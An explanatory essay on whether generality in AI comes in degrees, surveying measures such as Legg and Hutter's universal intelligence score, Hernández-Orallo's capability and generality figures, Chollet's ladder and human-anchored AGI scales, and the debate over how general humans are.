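# Degrees of generality in AI: whether systems much more general than humans could be built, and what follows for forecasts and rules

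## What does it mean for an intelligence to be more or less general?

An intelligence's generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn to do, while its capability is how difficult a task it can manage. A chess engine is extremely capable at chess but has hardly any generality. Writers on artificial intelligence have often divided systems into "narrow" AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others see generality as a matter of degree, with many levels and no line between narrow and general. Some of them add that humans are not at the highest level, so people could in principle build systems much more general than themselves. If they are right, a forecast of AGI is about reaching one level of generality rather than the highest, and this also bears on laws and safety rules that apply only to "general" systems.

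### From Deep Blue to language models

The usual illustration of generality is a series of game-playing programs. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, beat the human world champion in 1997. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how programs of this type work. Human experts pick out the features of a position that matter, such as material and king safety, and each feature gets a carefully tuned weight. A fast search then runs through a vast tree of possible move sequences. Almost none of this carries over to another problem without a lot of human labour, and Deep Blue could not play even checkers, a simpler game.

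AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, replaced handwritten rules for judging positions with a neural network. The network learned from professional games and then from games against itself. The finished program was as narrow as Deep Blue, but the method used to build it was less tied to one game. For its successor, AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues gave a single algorithm the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and no other knowledge of the games. They used the same settings for all three, apart from one noise term scaled to the number of legal moves. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. It played a hundred-game match against Stockfish without losing a game.

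Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. So the training method became more general between Deep Blue and AlphaZero, but each trained player was still a specialist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the same progression in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the algorithms behind AlphaGo also worked for chess and Atari video games, and call them more general for that reason. That seems right about the algorithms, though it isn't true of any one trained network.

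A finished language model can itself do a wide range of tasks. The same network writes essays, translates, produces computer code and gives advice without being retrained in between. Its original training task, predicting the next word of a text, was fairly narrow. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that this task is special, because doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article by the journalist George Musser, reports Agüera y Arcas's view that the set of things one can ask of such a model "becomes open-ended".

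*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates generality on a scale from G.0 to G.5. It places AlphaGo at G.1, a single speciality, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3, mastery of several different domains. AlphaZero is hard to place because the algorithm seems to belong at G.2, which covers families of related tasks such as board games, while each trained copy belongs at G.1.

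### Four properties with one name

Arguments about generality go wrong partly because people confuse the method used to build a system with the system itself, and partly because the word "generality" covers at least four properties.

In the simplest sense, a system is more general if it has mastered more tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses "generality" in this sense, to mean the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance.

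Generality also depends on how even a system's abilities are. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and plotting the results as a profile against a sample of people. A system that is very weak in one faculty will probably fail at some everyday task that most people manage, however strong it is in the others. Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged.

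A count or a profile need not involve learning, but many writers consider learning central to generality. Murray Shanahan, whose definition Morris and colleagues review, describes AGI as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly advise judging generality by how much a thing learns, not how much it knows. Their example is two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, and so do better on a test that covered only those, but Beth can drive anywhere in town and find a way round the rush-hour traffic.

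In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) grades generality by how far a system can go beyond what it has already encountered. A tic-tac-toe program that runs through every possible position does not generalise at all, since nothing is new to it. An image classifier that recognises cats it has never seen generalises locally. A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly. The most general systems could take up entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with the old ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside biology.

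The remaining property is speed of learning, and Chollet's paper is the best-known argument for putting it first. A developer with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can get a system to any level of skill at a task, so a high score is little evidence of the system's own ability to generalise. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skill, across a given scope of tasks and after allowing for what it knew at the start. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, has a similar complaint about current models. He says a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet.

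These properties don't always occur together in practice. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a large but fixed repertoire is weak evidence that a system can adapt, and fast learning inside one narrow family of tasks is weak evidence of breadth. An invented example helps show how much the choice of property matters. Systems A and B each attempt ten families of tasks, scored out of 100. The last two columns of the table give the number of practice examples each system needs before it scores 70.

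| Task family | A's score | B's score | Examples A needs | Examples B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 95 | 65 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Programming | 95 | 60 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Board games | 90 | 60 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Translation | 90 | 65 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Legal drafting | 85 | 55 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Medical diagnosis | 85 | 55 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Route planning | 20 | 55 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Music composition | 15 | 50 | 200 | 6,000 |
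| Negotiation | 10 | 50 | never gets there | 6,000 |
| Home-repair advice | 15 | 55 | never gets there | 4,000 |

Which system is more general depends on the measure. If mastery means a score of 70, A has mastered six families and B none, but if the pass mark is 50, B has mastered all ten and A still only six. B is also far more even, with 15 points between its best and worst scores against 85 for A. With enough practice, B can reach 70 in all ten families, while A can do so in only eight. But A learns faster in route planning and music, the two families where neither system scores 70 yet but both can learn to. It needs 40 times fewer examples than B in route planning and 30 times fewer in music.

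Averaging does not get rid of the problem. Let s be a system's score on a family and w the weight of that family, with the weights adding up to 1. The average is then

G = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

With equal weights, A scores 60 and B scores 57. If the last four families count double, A falls to 47 and B to 56. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines generality this way, as expected performance over a set of tasks with a probability attached to each. This definition usefully makes the weights explicit, but it lets high scores on some families offset failure on others. With equal weights, a system that scores 100 on six families and 0 on the other four gets the same 60 as a system that scores 60 on all ten.

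Generality is still a meaningful idea, but the statement "A is more general than B" is incomplete on its own. *Physical AI* lists the missing parts as a scope, a performance standard and a resource budget. In the invented case, these are the ten families, the pass mark and the supply of practice examples. What a system can do and what it can learn to do are closest to the ordinary meaning of generality, and it seems best to report evenness and learning speed as separate figures.

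### Breadth, strength and speed

Musser calls the level of intelligence a second dimension, independent of generality. For example, pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were broad but barely articulate.

Burnell and colleagues measure a system's response speed separately from the ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that he could do everything OpenAI's new model Astra does for him, only more slowly. That is one expert's impression of his own work, but it clearly describes a system that is faster than one person without having a broader range of abilities.

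The boundaries between breadth, capability and speed are a little soft. A self-driving car that identifies a hazard two seconds too late has failed to avoid it, so when a task has a deadline, speed determines whether a system can do the task at all. A club player and a grandmaster can both play chess, but they differ in capability. If the task is made harder, such as "beat a grandmaster", they differ in breadth, because only the grandmaster can do it. Anyone comparing two systems therefore has to decide first how to divide up the tasks.

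### General, human-level, superintelligent, universal

A general intelligence need not be human-level, though people easily conflate the two because humans are the standard example. A mind could learn a little of almost anything and never get beyond the standard of a young child. Morris and colleagues describe something close to this as "Emerging AGI", which covers a wide range of non-physical tasks at a level equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. In 2023 they put ChatGPT in this category. In the opposite case, a hundred separate expert programs behind one menu might match people task for task. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects, however, that very large collections of narrow abilities can come close to meeting a task-counting definition of AGI and still lack what the definition was meant to capture.

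"Human-level" is also hard to define, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of those adults the system beats. This makes "human-level" measurable, but only as standing relative to people, on tasks that people chose. Chollet reserves "generality" for the space of tasks within human experience and admits that it is general only in a limited sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes the habit of equating human intelligence with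 generality to "the urge for self-flattery". Whatever the motive, a measure made only of human tasks cannot detect breadth beyond them.

The term AGI has had this ambiguity from the start. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article about military technology, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's use, coined it again as a title for a book by Goertzel. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. OpenAI's charter instead reserves the term for systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues think many earlier definitions come closest to their own "Competent AGI", which performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with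 Astra, Musser replied that by some older definitions it had been here for years and by others it was still missing essential faculties.

Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. AlphaZero does not qualify because it far surpasses humans in only three games. A system that did everything people do vastly better, but nothing else, would qualify, so superintelligence does not have to be broader than humanity.

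Universality is the ability to handle every task in some unrestricted class, such as all computable tasks. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical agent, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as provably optimal across all computable environments but uncomputable, so no one can build it. Chollet uses the word in a slightly narrower sense, to mean the ability to handle any task that could practically be tackled within our universe, and he doesn't consider even that a reasonable goal for AI. A system could be far more general than humans without coming close to universality.

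### Three claims in one thesis

The thesis that people could build systems much more general than themselves contains three claims, and one can accept each without having to accept the next.

Generality has degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state this explicitly, and the series of systems from Deep Blue onward makes it hard to deny. Classification schemes have been slower to reflect it. Morris and colleagues distinguish six levels of performance but only two categories of generality, "narrow" and "general". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between them. Generality also need not increase smoothly. Agüera y Arcas suspects that once a system masters language, it can go on to learn most other tasks, which would mean a large jump in the middle of the scale. One could also hold that there are many degrees of generality below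 the human level and none above it.

The second claim is that humans are not the upper limit of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale cannot represent this, because its highest level, G.5, is the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. That is a choice about what to measure, not evidence that no mind could be more general. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human intelligence is not universal, since the best engines play chess at a strength that no unaided person can learn to match within the time limits of the game. This example shows a limit on how well humans perform a task they can do, so it counts against human breadth only if "chess at engine strength" is a separate task. It also applies only to people without tools. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves start by noting that people outfly falcons and outdive whales in machines they designed,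 so exceeding the breadth of one unaided person is very different from exceeding the breadth of humanity with its tools.

The third claim is that engineers can, in practice, build systems more general than humans. This could be false even if the second claim is true. AIXI is more general than humans, but nobody can build it. Other designs that are possible in principle may need more data or computing power than anyone can supply, or developers may choose cheaper specialized systems instead.

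Yudkowsky had earlier set out the core of the thesis in an online encyclopedia entry on general intelligence, where he suggested that an AI able to rewrite its own code might have more widely applicable intelligence than humans do. In their 2025 supplement, he and Soares repeat that generality "admits of degrees", but concede that there is no mature formal theory of it yet. They can say only that a mind is more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, and they acknowledge that they cannot quantify the environments. Some comparisons don't require them to. AlphaZero's algorithm can learn chess, the only game Deep Blue could play, and two other games, so it is more general under any choice of weights. Systems A and B are harder to compare because each can do things that the other can't. Without a theory, or at least an agreed set of tasks and weights, there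 is no fact about which of them is more general.

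## How can degrees of generality be measured?

Researchers have proposed several sets of tasks and weights for comparing how general two systems are. The most inclusive counts every task a computer could simulate, while most of the others count only tasks that people do. Several of those cap scores at the human level, so a system far more general than people would get the same score as one that only matched them.

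### A score over every computable task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action.

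One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this form.

Their score for an agent is

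Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action (or a probability for each possible action).
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The environment may involve chance, as the coin game does, as long as a program can give the probabilities.
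- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. That program has to run on some particular general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

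The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all have an equal share. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and the weights likewise favour agents that expect simple patterns.

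For example, suppose the sum covers only three environments. A specialist plays a board game perfectly but does badly at everything else, while a simple learner picks up easy patterns but can't play the game at all.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep repeating one action | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two actions | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
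| Win a board game | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0 |

The specialist scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/64, or about 0.053. The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.6/8 + 0, or 0.300. An agent with full reward everywhere would get about 0.391. A program for a real board game would be far longer than six bits, so perfect play would add even less than 1/64.

Legg and Hutter make the same comparison with Deep Blue, ranking it below a very crude program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue ranks lower because it only plays chess, while the crude program exploits at least some regularity in almost every environment.

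AIXI, the mathematical agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter leave the human score open. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but point out that much of the brain is set up to process information from the human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Humans therefore score below the maximum, but nobody knows by how much.

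In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a single agent combining the abilities of the machines of 2020 would outperform any one person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. This is a conjecture, since no one has computed either score. No program can calculate K in general, so any practical test has to approximate. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition that is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

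### The choice of reference machine

The same environment can take a short program on one computer and a long one on another. This hardly matters for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, because switching computers changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. In the Legg-Hutter score, however, the length is an exponent, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and 20 extra bits reduce it to about a millionth.

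In the toy case, suppose another machine has the rules of the board game built in. The game now takes 2 bits, repeating an action takes 6 and alternating takes 5. The specialist's score rises to about 0.255 and the learner's falls to 0.033, which reverses their ranking although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that agents' relative scores could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, without some restriction on the reference machine, there is no limit to how much the choice of machine can distort the scores.

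Leike and Hutter proved that some choice of reference machine gives any version of AIXI a score near the bottom. For each version, there is an environment where its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. A program can describe this environment, so some reference machine gives it nearly all of the weight. With that machine, AIXI scores almost 0 and the best agents score almost 1. Leike and Hutter also proved that any behaviour a program can produce, including doing nothing, can score as close to the top as one likes with a suitable reference machine. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

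The choice of reference machine also affects how far above humans a system could score for generality. If a program could in principle reproduce a person's behaviour, that person would score very nearly the maximum under some reference machine, and no system could score much higher under it.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Their proofs don't show that ordinary reference machines would score ordinary agents differently. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. One earlier attempt at a definition let universal machines simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but none exists. Another option is to accept only machines that have a short translation to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter's proposal therefore still requires a choice of weights, because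 the choice of computer determines them.

Without weights, one agent can be called more general than another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. AlphaZero's algorithm is more general than Deep Blue by this rule when the tasks are board games. But the rule never ranks one agent above another over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter show that for any agent, one can build an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes any agent that acts differently. One such environment rewards playing just as Deep Blue plays. A comparison without weights therefore needs a restricted set of tasks, which someone has to choose, just as someone has to choose the weights.

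A program can also get a high score without learning. Leike and Hutter prove that an ordinary program can get as close to AIXI's score as one likes by storing AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table, because rewards after that point add very little. The table would be absurdly large, but the proof shows that the Legg-Hutter score measures only results. Chollet would group this program with the tic-tac-toe player that has every position worked out in advance.

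### How success falls off with difficulty

Legg and Hutter weight environments by the length of their descriptions, which reflects complexity rather than difficulty. They describe a very complicated environment that has a long description but is trivially easy, because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, sorts tasks by difficulty instead. He objects that a few very simple tasks take up most of the weight in the Legg-Hutter score. Because any real agent has limited resources and so can't succeed at everything, he defines a fully general agent as one that solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty. An agent that solves some hard tasks but fails at easy ones is more specialised.

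An agent's characteristic curve plots ψ(h), the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves, against h. Hernández-Orallo derives two main numbers from this curve.

Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality: 1/z, where z = √(2m − Ψ²) and m = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

Capability is the area under the curve. A similar area, m, gives more weight to harder successes, and z is the spread. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, m equals Ψ²/2 and the spread is zero. Moving any success from an easy task to a hard one increases m, which increases the spread and lowers generality.

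Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with the same number of items at each level. One agent, Steady, solves every item below 5 and none above. A second, Patchy, solves half the items at each level. A third, Inverted, solves only the items above 5.

| Agent | Items solved | Capability Ψ | m | Spread z | Generality 1/z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Patchy | 50% | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
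| Inverted | 50% | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three systems have the same average score and the same capability. *On the Measure of a Model* uses this kind of case to argue that an average alone is not enough, because it gives the same score to a system that fails only on trivial tasks and one that fails only on the hardest.

Patchy might be a specialist that answers every algebra question and no geometry questions, regardless of difficulty. The low generality figure shows this without anyone having to sort the items by subject first. Steady is also more predictable, because if it solves one item, there is no need to test it on easier ones.

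The figures are unusual because they describe a single agent. Psychologists normally study general intelligence through the g factor, a statistical measure of how far people who do well on one mental test also do well on others. The g factor describes a population, so adding or removing people can change it. As Hernández-Orallo notes, even a person's g score doesn't show whether that person fails systematically on one kind of task.

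### Results for people, animals and machines

Researchers have since computed both figures for people, other animals and AI systems. They put generality on a scale from −1 to +1, where Steady would score +1, Patchy 0 and Inverted −1.

In a test of 496 people on 23 mazes, average generality was only 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, which means they tended to fail on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

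In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. The people averaged 0.45. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved difficult series of that kind and failed on simple series of other kinds. A program not designed for letter series scored near the middle of the human range on both capability and generality.

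The comparison with other animals tested humans, macaques and six neural networks on photographs. Each saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two clear pictures matched it. Humans came first on both capability and generality, and one of the networks came second. Only humans and macaques were reliable on the least distorted pictures. The experiment covered a narrow range of difficulty, though, and pooled results from more than 1,400 people but only five monkeys, so close comparisons are risky.

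In sessions of up to 72 smells, ten rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had met earlier. Their success hardly depended on how many smells they had to remember, so most of the rats came out close to Patchy.

These tests suggest that an individual's capability and generality can diverge, so that one can be high while the other is low. They also give little support to Charles Spearman's old hypothesis that general ability matters less among the most able, since more capable groups were rarely less general. Humans tended to be more general than other animals and machines, but the machines were more general on one set of abstract exercises in which the subject had to learn from rewards.

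These AI systems all predate the current language models, so the rankings are out of date. The result with the abstract exercises still matters because it shows that a machine can score higher than humans on this measure, though it is less clear that the machine was broader in the ordinary sense.

### More even or wider

Hernández-Orallo's "generality" is closer to evenness than to breadth. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has infinite generality. An agent with the same sharp cutoff at difficulty 9 is more capable but no more general. If people also had a perfectly sharp cutoff, no system could be more general than people on this measure, even one that did everything people do and many other things.

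People sometimes get easy questions wrong, so a machine could score higher than they do by covering exactly the same subjects without making such mistakes. The higher score would reflect more consistent performance rather than a wider range of subjects.

The opposite case is also possible. Suppose a person solves every item up to difficulty 5 on the ten-point test, and a machine solves 70% of the items at every level. The machine's capability is 7 and the person's is 5, and the machine solves many items that the person can't. But the machine's spread is about 4.6, so its generality is about 0.22, while the person's is infinite. Someone who cares about range more than reliability would still call the machine more general.

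The claim that a system is "more general than humans" can mean at least two things: that it can handle a wider range of tasks, or that it performs more evenly across tasks. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. The view that generality is a matter of degree needs the first meaning to support the claim that minds could handle tasks beyond human reach. For many practical purposes evenness matters more, because users want to know whether a system that solves hard problems can also be relied on to solve easy ones.

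Hernández-Orallo's method can register width only through the choice of items. If every item is one that people invented and can solve, the test can't reveal a system's ability to do other things. The difficulty scale also matters, because switching from an ordinary scale to a logarithmic one changes the areas and therefore both figures. Hernández-Orallo argues that his approach is still less sensitive to the reference machine than the Legg-Hutter score. If difficulty is the length of a solution or the resources it requires, a new machine shifts it by a limited amount and doesn't multiply anything.

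Yampolskiy defines generality purely by width, calling an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. This definition needs no weights or difficulty scale, but it can rank two agents only when one can learn everything the other can, which is often not the case. Yampolskiy points out that animals can't learn chess and people can't learn to speak animal "languages", so by this standard humans aren't strictly more general than other species.

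### Ladders and levels

Chollet ranks generalisation in levels. Systems at the local level can handle variations that their designers foresaw, and systems at the broad level can also handle variations that nobody foresaw. He calls the human level generality. He added a level above it, universality, as a theoretical possibility, and placed nothing there.

The ladder therefore has room above humans, but no way to measure progress through it. A system with ten times the breadth of humanity would stay on the human rung, since it would still fall short of universality. The missing rungs probably result from Chollet's aims. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet calls general intelligence a spectrum and allows that people might build systems that surpass humans in two ways. They could generalise more powerfully, learning the same tasks from less experience, because there is no reason to treat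 human efficiency as an upper limit. They could also have a broader scope of application, which would mean learning more tasks.

Morris and colleagues base their performance levels on human percentiles. Competent means matching the median skilled adult, Expert means reaching at least the 90th percentile, Exceptional means reaching at least the 99th, and Superhuman means outperforming everyone. They compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so they would compare its written English only with that of literate, fluent speakers.

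The percentiles work well up to the best human performance. Above that there is only one level, which Morris and colleagues label artificial superintelligence. It includes both a system slightly better than the best person at everything and one a million times better. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring the percentages of adults that a system beats, but these have the same limit, because no system can beat more than 100% of a sample.

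This scheme has even fewer gradations for width, since a system is either narrow or general. Percentiles of skilled adults also don't work for tasks that nobody can do, because there are no skilled adults to sample. For example, software can estimate from a photograph of someone's retina whether that person smokes, which Yampolskiy lists among the things that people can't do unaided.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the two-way split between narrow and general AI and propose a scale from G.0 to G.5 to replace it. The scale separates AlphaGo from ChatGPT-3.5 without calling either fully general, and it gives regulators and developers more information than a yes or no. It is a clear improvement on the two-way split up to the human level, but it has no levels above G.5 to distinguish a system with human breadth from a much broader one.

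### Scores built from human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many colleagues, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

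Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a system that matches the adult standard on all ten gets 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which is an example of jaggedness.

The 10-point limit on each ability stops a system from making up for a weakness by being superhuman at something else, such as mathematics. The total still hides some gaps. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, although a person who could never form a new memory would struggle with most jobs. The scale is also designed to stop at the human level, so it measures how much of the human standard a system has met but not any breadth beyond it.

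Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this sort of ceiling. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each test question on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields. The ratings start at 0, for a question that makes no such demand, and the top category is open-ended. They then look at how a model's success declines as the demand on one scale rises, much as Hernández-Orallo does with difficulty. The model's ability on that scale is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success.

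Suppose a question demands level 3 in logical reasoning and level 1 in knowledge of chemistry. A model with abilities of 4 and 2 will probably answer it, but one with 5 and 0 may fail despite its stronger reasoning. Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 63 tasks and 15 language models, and the profiles helped them predict which new questions a model would get right.

ADeLe seems the most useful of the human-based measures for comparing current systems, because it shows where a system is strong and how hard the questions were. It also allows for abilities far above any person's. But its 18 scales come from what people understand about thinking, so it leaves much less room for superhuman breadth. A system could exceed the top of every scale and still have abilities that none of them covers.

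The table lists what each measure covers, what it is anchored to and how far up it goes.

| Measure | What it measures | Anchor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's score | Expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | A reference machine | AIXI's score, which programs can approach but not reach |
| Hernández-Orallo's capability | Total success across levels of difficulty | A difficulty scale | None, as long as the test has harder items |
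| Hernández-Orallo's generality | How sharply success stops as difficulty rises | The same difficulty scale | A perfect step, which even a weak agent can have |
| Chollet's ladder | How unfamiliar a task the system can handle | The range of human experience | Universality, one rung above humans |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Percentiles of skilled adults | Better than every person, with only two categories of breadth |
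| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels | The span of domains a system has mastered | Human cognitive tasks | G.5, all of those tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Ten abilities, with equal points for each | A well-educated adult | 100%, the human standard |
| Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe | The level of demand a system can meet on each of 18 scales | Written descriptions of each demand level | None on any one scale, but the list of scales is fixed |

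## How general are humans?

Most measures of generality use people as the reference point, so they show little about how general people are. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that human minds, given enough speed and memory, can already think anything an AI could. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher formerly at Meta, believes people are specialists who only seem general to themselves. Yudkowsky takes a position between these two and considers people far more general than chimpanzees but well short of the most general minds that could exist.

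People who argue about how general humans are don't always have the same humans in mind. An argument that holds for humanity with all its libraries and machines may fail for one person without tools.

### The argument from Turing machines

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine can do whatever any other does if its input includes the other machine's table. A system is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory.

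Deutsch's argument has four steps.

1. The human brain is Turing-complete. The easiest way to see this is that a person with pencil and paper can follow any table of rules by hand.
2. All thinking is computation, in brains and machines alike.
3. The brain can therefore carry out any thought an AI can, unless it runs out of time or memory.
4. Technology can supply more of both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking.

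Deutsch concludes that AGIs could never surpass humans the way humans surpass insects. Some people doubt his argument because they suspect that love or mathematical insight needs special hardware in the brain. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that any such hardware would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out the right signals could do the same job.

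Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar argument in a public dispute with LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that the term really means human-level intelligence. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

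*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, goes further and treats general intelligence as all or nothing, like Turing-completeness. On this account, a universally capable system needs a way to build a model of any environment, however unfamiliar, and an algorithm that can use any such model to make plans. A system with only the model-builder might describe a new environment correctly but be unable to plan what to do there. The essay credits nearly all humans with general intelligence and argues that they fall short of superintelligence only because their brains have limited computing power and can't freely rewrite their own instincts.

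Even if universality is all or nothing, the abilities behind it can grow gradually, and they can keep growing after a mind becomes universal. So such a threshold would not show that all minds beyond it have the same range in practice.

### What finite time, memory and attention do to it

A lot depends on the words "enough time and memory". Suppose an AI needs 10¹⁵ elementary steps to reach a conclusion, and its hardware performs them in one second. A person doing one step per second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years.

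People run out of memory much sooner. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications, which is tedious on paper and which almost no one can do in their head. An unaided brain isn't strictly a Turing machine, because it doesn't have unlimited memory. No physical computer does either, though some have far more memory than others.

Lapses of attention also limit what people can do. If a careful person makes a mistake once in every 1,000 steps, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Checking each step would help but take even longer.

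In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and two other researchers answer Hassabis on these grounds. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but argue that if brains are, finite time, memory and attention still confine people to a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

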